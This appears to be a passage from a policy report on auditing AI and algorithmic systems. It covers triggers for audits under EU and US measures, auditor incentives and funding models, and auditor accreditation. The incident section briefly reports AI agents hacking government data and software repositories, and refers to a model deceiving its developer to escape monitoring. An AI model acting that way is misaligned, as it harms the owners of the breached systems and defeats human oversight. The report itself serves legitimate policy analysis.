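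Auditors told Groves that the law still gave them a standard test and led some companies to adopt wider safeguards. One interviewee saw it as a first attempt that was bound to turn out badly. A second attempt could cheaply fix the worst flaw by requiring every employer that uses screening software to file a short statement. Employers that claim an exemption would also have to file and give their reason. The regulator would then have a list of employers to sample from.

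### The largest platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem because a public authority decides which services are covered. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines as "very large" if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and publishes the list. Under Article 37, each must undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

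The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act, which is a much broader task than calculating an impact ratio. These duties include assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society, explaining its recommendation systems and giving vetted researchers access to data. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

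The platforms published the first reports in late November 2024. The auditors generally found that a platform met most of its duties but not all, so several platforms received a negative overall opinion. Compliance was far better than in New York, at least in the narrow sense that the audits took place and the public could read the results. The overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform behaves, because a platform that failed one minor duty gets the same label as one that failed ten important ones.

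Companies have gone to court to get off the list. The online retailer Zalando argued that only customers exposed to goods from outside sellers should count, which would have cut its total from 83 million users to about 30 million. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not separate those customers from the rest, and Amazon lost a similar bid to get off the list that November. Staying under the threshold is a more effective way to avoid being listed. The messaging service Telegram, for example, reported 41 million EU users in early 2024. Platforms count their own users, although the Commission can demand the data behind the figure.

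The Commission does not wait for audits before opening proceedings. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

### Incidents and regulators' orders

An annual audit may come many months after something goes wrong. An incident can trigger an examination immediately, as a crash does for the National Transportation Safety Board, but somebody has to define what counts as an incident.

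Two American texts from 2026 define safety incidents differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a theft would count as soon as it happened. Kalkar and colleagues describe breaches in 2026 in which AI agents hacked into government data and outside software repositories. Under the Illinois definition, such a breach would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below a billion dollars, unless the model had also deceived its developer to escape monitoring.

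In Illinois, a developer must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours and state officials must review the report, but the incident does not trigger an audit. An auditing body could go further by automatically examining a system after certain incidents, including near misses, which are more common than disasters and offer lessons without the same harm.

A regulator's order can be harder to avoid, because the regulator chooses what to audit. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent expert to review a firm at the firm's expense, a power that Kalkar and colleagues adapt for AI. Similarly, under the Digital Services Act, once the Commission finds that a very large platform has broken the rules, the platform's plan to fix the breach must include an independent audit.

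An order to undergo audits can achieve little when the audit examines the wrong things, as Facebook's case shows. Under a 2012 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the privacy controls were working effectively. But during that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of its users.

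### The American measures of 2026

US lawmakers took up AI auditing in earnest in 2026, but most of what they enacted prepares for audits without requiring any.

| Measure | Who must undergo an audit | Main dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers, every year | From January 2028 | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Criteria for auditors by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | Law |
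| Connecticut pilot | Nobody, but companies can volunteer | October 2027 to March 2031 | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Large AI developers, every year | From one year after enactment | Bill |

**Illinois** requires some AI developers to hire an auditor. California and New York already regulate the same developers but do not have this requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law applies to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers such harm only if it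 arises from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping human control.

Each year an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied. Computing operations and revenue are much harder to argue about than the meaning of "substantially assist". From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves to the state. The law would still not cover a well-funded laboratory with few paying customers, however dangerous its models were.

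The larger gap is that the auditor checks a developer against risk thresholds and safeguards that the developer chose itself. The law lists only the topics that a framework must address, so a developer could promise little, keep its promises and receive a clean report. The penalties are also modest for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues give the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered.

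California passed two laws that create a supply of auditors before there is a duty to hire them. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). It does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a public registry by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not perform audits that test compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

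A California company's main incentive to volunteer for an audit is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system was audited, although this does not settle the case. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the California laws as groundwork for future requirements (MLex, 2026). Virginia has only commissioned a study, which could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

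Connecticut will test a voluntary scheme under *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The act lets the consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), each of which proposes the harms it will check for and the level of risk it considers acceptable. If a company's model passes, the company can use the result as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for, but not against the state's attorney general. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction.

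The companies that volunteer will probably expect to pass, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The department must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, and the law provides no money beyond "available appropriations".

**The FRONTIER Act**, a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, goes furthest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes two main levels. A "large" developer has trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and, over three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. Counting spending brings in some of the well-funded laboratories that Illinois misses, but a laboratory with no revenue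 would still not qualify as "large".

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO to assess it continuously. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, not just whether it follows them. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This closes the gap in the Illinois law, but there is no agreed method for weighing, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

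The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though it requires them to take account of improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms allow developers to build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. As written, the bill could cover fewer and fewer of the models it is aimed at.

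In their survey of legislation as of October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still list the bill as introduced, with no further progress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The bill would bar states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk, so its passage could cancel Illinois's first audits before they begin.

### The White House accord

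The nearest deadline comes from an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. In early December, the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they will aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance.

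The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for completing an audit, so a company could fulfill it by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the audit was never completed. Other developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, are not among the six.

Still, a pledge can take effect years before a law. The accord's deadline is a year before the Illinois duty begins, and the six companies hiring auditors at once will create contracts and working practices that lawmakers may later copy. But Kalkar and colleagues worry that if evaluation on the developers' terms becomes normal, evaluators will learn to answer the developers' questions and neglect everyone else's.

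### Catastrophic risk or everyday harm

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophes involving the most capable models, while New York's law covers ordinary hiring decisions. The sharpest dispute over an auditing body's remit is probably which of these it should focus on.

The catastrophic definition leaves out a lot, including Michigan's false fraud findings. The $20 million settlement was only 2% of the billion-dollar threshold, and the harm came from many separate decisions rather than a "single incident". The software was also far from the frontier of AI. No audit duty in the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act would have applied to this case.

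Kalkar and colleagues argue for a wider remit. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know how a system performs in their own setting, and they cannot learn this by testing the underlying model alone. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may call for an independent audit. Kalkar and colleagues also object that a focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda, and they point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk.

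There are also good arguments for focusing audits on catastrophic risks. A catastrophe may be irreversible, while a rejected applicant can sometimes sue or apply elsewhere. A few developers are easier to supervise than thousands of employers, as New York discovered. Discrimination, consumer and employment laws already cover many everyday harms, but little existing law addresses an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Qualified auditors are also scarce, so a body that tried to cover every kind of harm might do its audits poorly.

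These arguments justify giving catastrophic risk its own auditors, but they do not justify leaving everyday systems unaudited. The existing laws work only if someone can prove a violation, which is difficult for a person who does not know that software made the decision. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon takes biologists and security specialists, while auditing a hiring tool takes statisticians and employment lawyers, so the two programmes would compete for money more than for people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on which risks are most important. Until there is, a body with both tasks would do well to give each a separate budget, because whoever sets the annual priorities could otherwise always justify putting a possible catastrophe ahead of an injustice that is already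 happening.

### How outsiders could request an audit

Suppose a tenants' association suspects that a landlord's screening software unfairly rejects people who receive housing benefits. Under the measures described above, the association could not force anyone to open an audit. New Yorkers can complain about a hiring tool, but the complaint may never reach the right office. In Illinois, members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but the state is allowed, not required, to review their reports, while it must review reports from developers. Users of online platforms in the EU can complain to a national regulator under the Digital Services Act, but the regulator decides whether to investigate.

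Older schemes in other fields give outsiders more power to start an investigation. Under a US law of 1970, workers can ask the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health to evaluate a possible health hazard where they work. Three employees' signatures are normally enough, and a union can also apply. The service is free, and the institute can keep the workers' names from the employer. The institute has a legal right to enter the workplace, but it can decline a request and cannot order the employer to change anything.

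Britain gives a stronger right to consumer groups that the government has designated, such as Citizens Advice. They can submit a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority, which must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones. In December the authority agreed that the problem was serious. The financial regulator later banned the practice for home and motor insurance.

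An auditing body could let any small group request an audit free of charge, and it could answer every request publicly, with reasons, by a fixed date. A request would need to name the system or the organisation using it, describe what happened to whom, and attach whatever evidence the group has. The group should not have to prove that an algorithm was responsible, since the audit is meant to establish that. The body's staff could help with the form, because otherwise well-funded organisations would write the best requests and win most of the audits.

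There would be more requests than auditors. Kalkar and colleagues list criteria for deciding which systems need independent verification, and the same list could help to rank requests. It includes how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, whether they can contest a decision, and whether an existing regulator could examine the system instead. A simple way to combine such factors is to estimate how much harm an audit would prevent for its cost:

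$$\text{priority} = \frac{N \times s \times p}{c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people affected each year, $s$ is the severity of the harm to each, $p$ is the chance that the audit finds a fault and someone fixes it, and $c$ is the cost of the audit in thousands of dollars.

Say the tenants' software screens 40,000 people a year. The harm is losing a chance at a flat, which has a severity of 1. An audit would cost $100,000 and have a 20% chance of a useful finding, so its priority is 80. A charity asks for an audit of a system that flags 3,000 benefit claimants a year for fraud. Losing benefits is much worse, so the severity is 10. This audit would cost $200,000 and have a 50% chance of a useful finding, so its priority is 75.

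The tenants rank first by a narrow margin. Raising the severity of losing benefits from 10 to 11 would increase the charity's score to 82.5 and reverse the order. No measurement can settle whether 10 or 11 is correct. The body should therefore publish its weights, let affected groups challenge them, and treat close scores as ties for a panel to break.

If the landlord can refuse to cooperate, an audit is less likely to lead to a fix. This lowers $p$ and moves the request down the list, which rewards the landlord for refusing. Scoring requests as if the auditee would cooperate removes that reward. The body could then report refusals to a regulator that can compel access.

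People will also try to manipulate the audit queue. A company might request audits of its competitors to burden them, so applicants should disclose their funders. If a campaign sends 10,000 identical letters, the auditing body should count them as one request, because the number of letters measures how well a group is organised, not how many people the system harms.

Finally, the body should keep part of its budget for auditing systems that nobody has complained about. It could choose some for their likely harm and others at random from a register of systems in use. The random audits would show how often systems without complaints have serious faults, and so whether the request system is missing the people who most need it.

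## Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

The auditee usually chooses and pays the auditor, whatever triggers the audit. This is true of employers in New York, the largest platforms in the EU, and the six AI companies that signed the White House accord. An auditor that hopes to keep a client therefore has a reason to be lenient.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. Let *G* be the future business it would gain by staying quiet, *p* the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. An auditor that cares only about money reports truthfully if

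$$p \times L > G$$

Suppose the client brings in $100,000 a year in profit and would stay four more years after a lenient report, so *G* is $400,000. Exposure would cost the auditor $2 million in fines and lost clients. Honesty pays only if *p*, the chance of exposure, is above 400,000 / 2,000,000, or 20%. At 10%, a false report earns the auditor $400,000 and costs it $200,000 on average.

A regulator could raise the fines, but an auditor cannot lose more than it has. If the firm is worth $500,000, *p* has to exceed 80%. This limit matters for AI because many auditors are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR, one of the best-known evaluators of AI models, had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

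Assigning auditors by lot lowers *G* instead. If a draw decides who audits the company next year, a lenient report wins no repeat business, so *G* falls towards zero and even a small chance of exposure is enough to deter leniency. *G* may stay above zero, because the company can still reward a friendly auditor with a consulting contract or a bribe. The inequality also leaves out effort. An honest audit takes more work than a careless one, so an auditor that nobody checks can save money by making up the numbers, even if it was chosen by lot.

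*G* includes access to models as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers admit evaluators voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model. Even a non-profit that charges nothing faces this pressure. Brundage and colleagues add that bias in a client's favour can be unconscious, and penalties are unlikely to deter people who believe they are being fair.

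### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best evidence that better incentives make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Farmers there sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and in 1996 the state's High Court ordered polluting plants to undergo audits by private firms, which the plants hired and paid. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the research, nobody involved thought the system worked. An official at the state's pollution control board said the plants paid barely enough for an auditor to measure pollution properly.

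The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the board to test a replacement, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

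- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks closely.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The improvement appeared even within firms that audited plants under both systems, so it did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

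Air and water pollution from the plants then fell by 28%, mostly at the dirtiest ones, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from a truthful report because the board reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. If the board had never punished anyone, accurate readings might have changed little.

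The experiment shows the effect of the whole package but cannot separate the effects of its parts, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Random assignment and central payment lowered *G* and back-checks raised *p*, and either change might have been enough alone. The accuracy bonus began a year later, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, since auditors were also learning how seriously to take the back-checks. Some of the gain may also have come from a fixed fee large enough to cover a proper audit.

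Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not consent until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. But according to 3ie, as of 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports and nobody was repeating measurements on site. 3ie suspects a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from existing auditors. Auditors had lost much of the reward for leniency but were still unlikely to be caught. J-PAL presents the 80% and 28% figures alongside the statewide reform, but they come from a version with back-checks, and J-PAL gives no comparable results for the version without them.

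Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme and kept their existing rules, under which plants certify their own compliance. India's national government went further. Rule 13 of its Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) requires random assignment of auditors, but rule 3 still mentions audits that the company assigns, so it is unclear which audits the requirement covers. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also require a designated agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include back-checks.

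The Gujarat method would suit some algorithm audits well. A second auditor with the same applicant records could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio in an afternoon. It is much harder to back-check a conclusion that a developer's safeguards against misuse are adequate, because two honest experts may disagree about it. For judgements like that, *p* will probably stay low, so reducing *G* matters more.

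### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, the credit rating agencies had a large *G* and little fear of exposure. Banks paid the fees and shopped around for top grades, and an agency generally earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. A few investment banks also brought in much of the business, so offending one was expensive.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities that received the top grade in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. Standard & Poor's, a rival agency, agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over its ratings, about eight years after the mortgage market collapsed. A penalty that comes years later does little to deter a manager who has to meet this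 year's sales target.

Credit rating agencies could not easily have charged someone other than the sellers of securities. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription, and the agencies began charging sellers around 1970. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Business customers who commissioned audits of AI systems could have the same problem, since each would prefer to read an audit that somebody else had bought.

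In 2010 the US Senate voted for a remedy much like Gujarat's. A board would assign a credit rating agency to each new security, so the bank would still pay but could not choose the agency. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required regulators to study the idea first, and banks still choose their agencies today.

Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the White House accord, which lets each AI company choose its own auditor. The market for frontier audits would also depend on a few large clients, as the market for mortgage ratings did.

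### Other ways to fund audits

Several existing schemes separate at least some of the money from the person who receives it.

| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator's fee | Listed companies and brokers, by law | Each company still chooses its auditor | Pays only for the overseer |
| UK skilled person review | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | The expert may want other work from the firm |
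| US drug user fees | Drug companies, by law | The regulator, from its own staff | Industry helps to negotiate deadlines |
| Oversight Board trust | Meta, voluntarily | Trustees and existing members | Meta decides whether to add money |
| Proposed pooled fund | AI companies, by law | An independent committee | Nobody has tried it for AI |

**An accounting support fee** funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies. PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains that the fee generally applies to companies worth more than $75 million on the US stock market and to investment companies worth more than $500 million. Larger brokers also pay it. Refusing to pay is illegal.

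The statute, in the copy at PolicyRisk, divides the amount due from companies, or from a class of them, by market value:

$$\text{company's fee} = \text{total due} \times \frac{\text{company's market value}}{\text{market value of all paying companies}}$$

The PCAOB's fee for 2026 totals $280.3 million from companies and $25.7 million from brokers, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). If all the companies were in one class, a company with 0.1% of their combined market value would owe about $280,000. Small companies pay very little. In the fee's early days, just under two-thirds of companies paid $1,000 or less and the largest 1,000 paid 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

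This fee frees the overseer from depending on any one company, but it does not change the auditor's incentives, because every listed company still hires and pays its audit firm. A similar levy on AI companies could support a strong supervisor of auditors without changing *G*.

A levy also doesn't guarantee political independence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must approve the PCAOB's budget, and the fee cannot exceed the costs the law allows it to recover. The 2026 budget of $362.1 million is 9.4% smaller than the previous year's and cuts board members' pay. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) also records that the White House budget office applied general federal spending limits to the PCAOB. These limits hold back $20.6 million for 2026, even though companies and brokers pay the fee.

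In **the UK's skilled person review**, the firm always pays, and the Financial Conduct Authority either appoints the expert itself or leaves the appointment to the firm. An expert whom the regulator appoints has less to gain by pleasing the firm, since the regulator also decides who gets the next review. But many suitable experts work for consultancies, which may hope to sell the firm something else. The regulator also orders these reviews one at a time, so they don't provide a steady income for a new auditing profession. Kalkar and colleagues would use a similar panel of experts only for extra assessments, with independent approval of the scope and budget.

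**Drug user fees** have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, to review new medicines since 1992. Companies cannot choose their reviewer. In return for the fees, the FDA commits to review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. Companies that pay for a review may therefore influence its speed even when they cannot choose the reviewer. The FDA also relies heavily on trials that the companies run themselves, so an AI auditor with the same arrangement would be judging the developer's own tests.

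The Oversight Board trust received $130 million from Meta to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. Meta cannot take the money back, so it cannot punish the board for an unwelcome decision by cancelling that year's budget. But Meta decides whether to add more, so the board has more reason to worry about Meta's opinion as the money runs down. A permanent endowment would avoid this, but at a 4% annual return it would take about $550 million to produce $22 million a year.

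Governments can also share the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and separate committees oversee the research and review its results. In 2000 the institute published a re-analysis of a disputed study that had linked fine particles to early deaths. It confirmed the link, a result the manufacturers would not have wanted. However, the institute studies a shared problem and does not publish verdicts on individual sponsors, who might be less willing to accept them.

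### A pooled fund for AI audits

Kalkar and colleagues combine parts of these models into a fund that would pay the auditors themselves. It would work like this:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance.
2. One body decides which IVOs are qualified. A separately governed administrator collects the fees, and neither companies nor IVOs have a role in governing it.
3. IVOs bid for each audit by submitting a plan and a price. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks the plans for technical quality, security and expertise, and compares prices only among those that pass. If several qualify, it can rotate the work between them.
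4. The company may object to the chosen IVO if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO has collected its data and again when it submits its final assessment. The IVO earns no more for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.

The fund also keeps a reserve for repeating audits and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original IVO can veto its use. This is the closest the proposal comes to Gujarat's back-checks, but Gujarat's auditors knew in advance that engineers would repeat a fixed share of their readings, chosen at random. The reserve pays for repeat audits when documented evidence justifies them, so it would probably be a weaker deterrent unless the fund also promised some random repeats.

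The fee would reflect both the expected work and the size of the company, which can point in different directions. Imagine three developers with annual revenues of $20 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion, whose audits cost $9 million, $8 million and $8 million. If each pays for its own audit, the smallest spends 0.8% of its revenue and the largest 0.045%. If they share the $25 million in proportion to revenue, each spends 0.1%:

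| Developer's revenue | Cost of its audit | Fee in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $9 million | $20 million |
| $4 billion | $8 million | $4 million |
| $1 billion | $8 million | $1 million |

Fees based on revenue are easier on small companies, but one developer now supplies 80% of the pool. If that developer went to court instead of paying, most audits could stop. The PCAOB avoids this problem by collecting from thousands of companies. An AI fund could reduce the risk by holding a year's costs in reserve and by extending the fee to businesses that use AI in high-risk ways. Kalkar and colleagues want the fee extended this way as the market grows.

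Choosing IVOs by the quality of their past work should produce better audits than a lottery would, but it would also give IVOs a reason to please the committee that chooses them. A government that wanted its AI industry to grow quickly might appoint a committee that preferred lenient auditors. Drawing lots among all the bidders that meet the technical standard would reduce this risk, though it would sometimes pass over the best bidder.

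Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But the policy limit caps that loss. An insurer that has sold $100 million of cover owes the same after a $1 billion disaster as after a $10 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that could distinguish between the two risks. Insurers are therefore better suited to funding audits for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on all these alternatives too limited to recommend one, and they call for research.

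### Conflicts that remain after the fee is fixed

A pooled fund removes the client's control over the audit fee, but the client can still offer the auditor other work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. If the client in the invented example also offered consulting work worth $600,000 in profit, *G* would rise to $1 million, and honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeded 50%. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* warns that this conflict of interest can survive even when a public body appoints the auditor.

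Lawmakers have mostly responded by banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors of listed companies to sell them certain services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. The EU's Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sold services related to the audited matters to that platform in the 12 months before the audit. The firm must also promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards, since the prospect of a contract can influence an auditor as much as an existing one. The Digital Services Act also forbids fees that depend on the result and prevents a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

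The words "related to the audited matters" would allow a large consultancy to audit a platform's content rules while selling the platform tax advice. A wider ban would be safer but would exclude many big firms, because they sell something to almost everyone. This issue already arises in AI. Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

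Owning shares creates a more direct conflict. New York City's rules for hiring tools disqualify an auditor with a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor, or a material indirect one. India's new rules are stricter and exclude anyone who has ever had a financial interest in the project, as well as close relatives of its owners. In frontier AI, a lifetime exclusion would rule out many of the people who understand the systems, because they once worked for a developer and were paid partly in shares. These shares can be hard to sell while the company is private. An auditing body could instead require staff to disclose them, sell them by a deadline, and stay off the relevant audits until they have sold. Shares in a competitor also create a conflict, since their owner could profit from a harsh report.

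People also move between auditors and the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period both for auditors who leave for industry and for people who move from industry into auditing, who might otherwise judge their own work. They also want disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms for audit contracts. In US financial auditing, a firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A longer wait would offer more protection, but AI developers pay so well that few specialists would accept one without compensation. An auditing body may have to pay departing staff during the wait, as some companies do when they stop employees from joining a competitor.

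### The case for letting the auditee choose and pay

An auditee that hires its own auditor can act quickly. The companies in the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to find one, and no pooled fund could be ready by then, because it would need a law, a fee schedule and staff. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* cautions that public appointment adds a layer of bureaucracy, which may delay audits and reduce their number. That is a serious drawback if a developer updates its models every few weeks.

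Direct hiring is also cheaper to run because it needs no levy, administrator or selection committee, and companies have a strong incentive to bargain over the price. But Gujarat's plants also bargained, and the audits they bought were largely worthless.

The argument from expertise is stronger. A developer knows which auditors understand its systems, and an auditor that returns every year gets to know them better. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts at US companies were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client than later. This may be because new auditors lack experience with the client, or because troubled companies change auditors more often. Still, under an annual lottery, almost every auditor would be new to the developer it audited.

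The auditing body could draw an auditor by lottery for a single four-year term, rather than every year, and exclude it from the next draw. The auditor would have time to learn the system, and a lenient report would not win it another term. The body could also avoid delays by approving a panel of auditors and a standard contract in advance. In Gujarat, software assigns auditors automatically, and the plants still pay for the audits. It matters much less that the company pays if the price is fixed and the company has no say in choosing the auditor.

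Until such a system exists, contracts can make audits more trustworthy when the audited company pays for them. The company could hire its auditor for several years at a fixed price, give up the right to cancel over unwelcome findings, and disclose whatever else it buys from the same firm. Listed companies in the United States must announce when they dismiss their financial auditor and disclose any serious disagreements with it over the accounts. Lawmakers could extend that duty to AI audits without first creating a fund.

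## Who may become an auditor

A lottery among auditors needs a list of people who may enter it, and for most algorithm audits nobody keeps one. New York City's rules require the auditor of a hiring tool to be impartial but set no test of skill. The Illinois law requires "competent" auditors but doesn't specify who judges competence, as Kalkar and colleagues note, and California's criteria may not arrive until January 2028. For now, the companies being audited mostly decide for themselves who is qualified. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

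### The steps of admission

If five statisticians who have studied hiring tools at a university set up a firm and wanted official standing as auditors, they would have no complete procedure to follow. Kalkar and colleagues write that this is because neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. Proposals and practice in other fields suggest what such a procedure might look like.

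A firm would start by applying to an accrediting body. Kalkar and colleagues propose that it show technical skill, knowledge of the field it wants to work in and documented quality controls, with the requirements scaled to its size. A firm of five, for example, might submit detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of setting up a compliance team. A firm's accreditation would also depend on its staff holding current individual certificates. One model for the accrediting body is ABET, a US non-profit that accredits engineering degrees. It uses expert reviewers, published criteria and a formal appeals process.

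Documents cannot show whether the five statisticians can find a fault, so the accreditor next gives them a proficiency test. They examine systems whose faults the accreditor already knows, and the accreditor checks their findings against those faults. Forensic laboratories test their staff in a similar way. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing some test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators do not know when they are being tested.

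A longer test better distinguishes good auditors from weak ones. If the accreditor plants 10 faults and sets the pass mark at 8, an auditor who catches 90% of faults passes 93% of the time, but one who catches only 60% still passes 17% of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the better auditor passes 96% of the time and the weaker one 5%. The test also needs some systems without faults, or an auditor who flagged everything would get full marks.

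The answer key is harder to write when the test covers AI systems. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model version, the settings or chance. A planted fault may therefore not appear in every run, so the test has to reward auditors who repeat their measurements. Kalkar and colleagues add that skill in applying a method does not make the method valid. All five statisticians could calculate a pooled impact ratio correctly and still miss the disparities in individual jobs.

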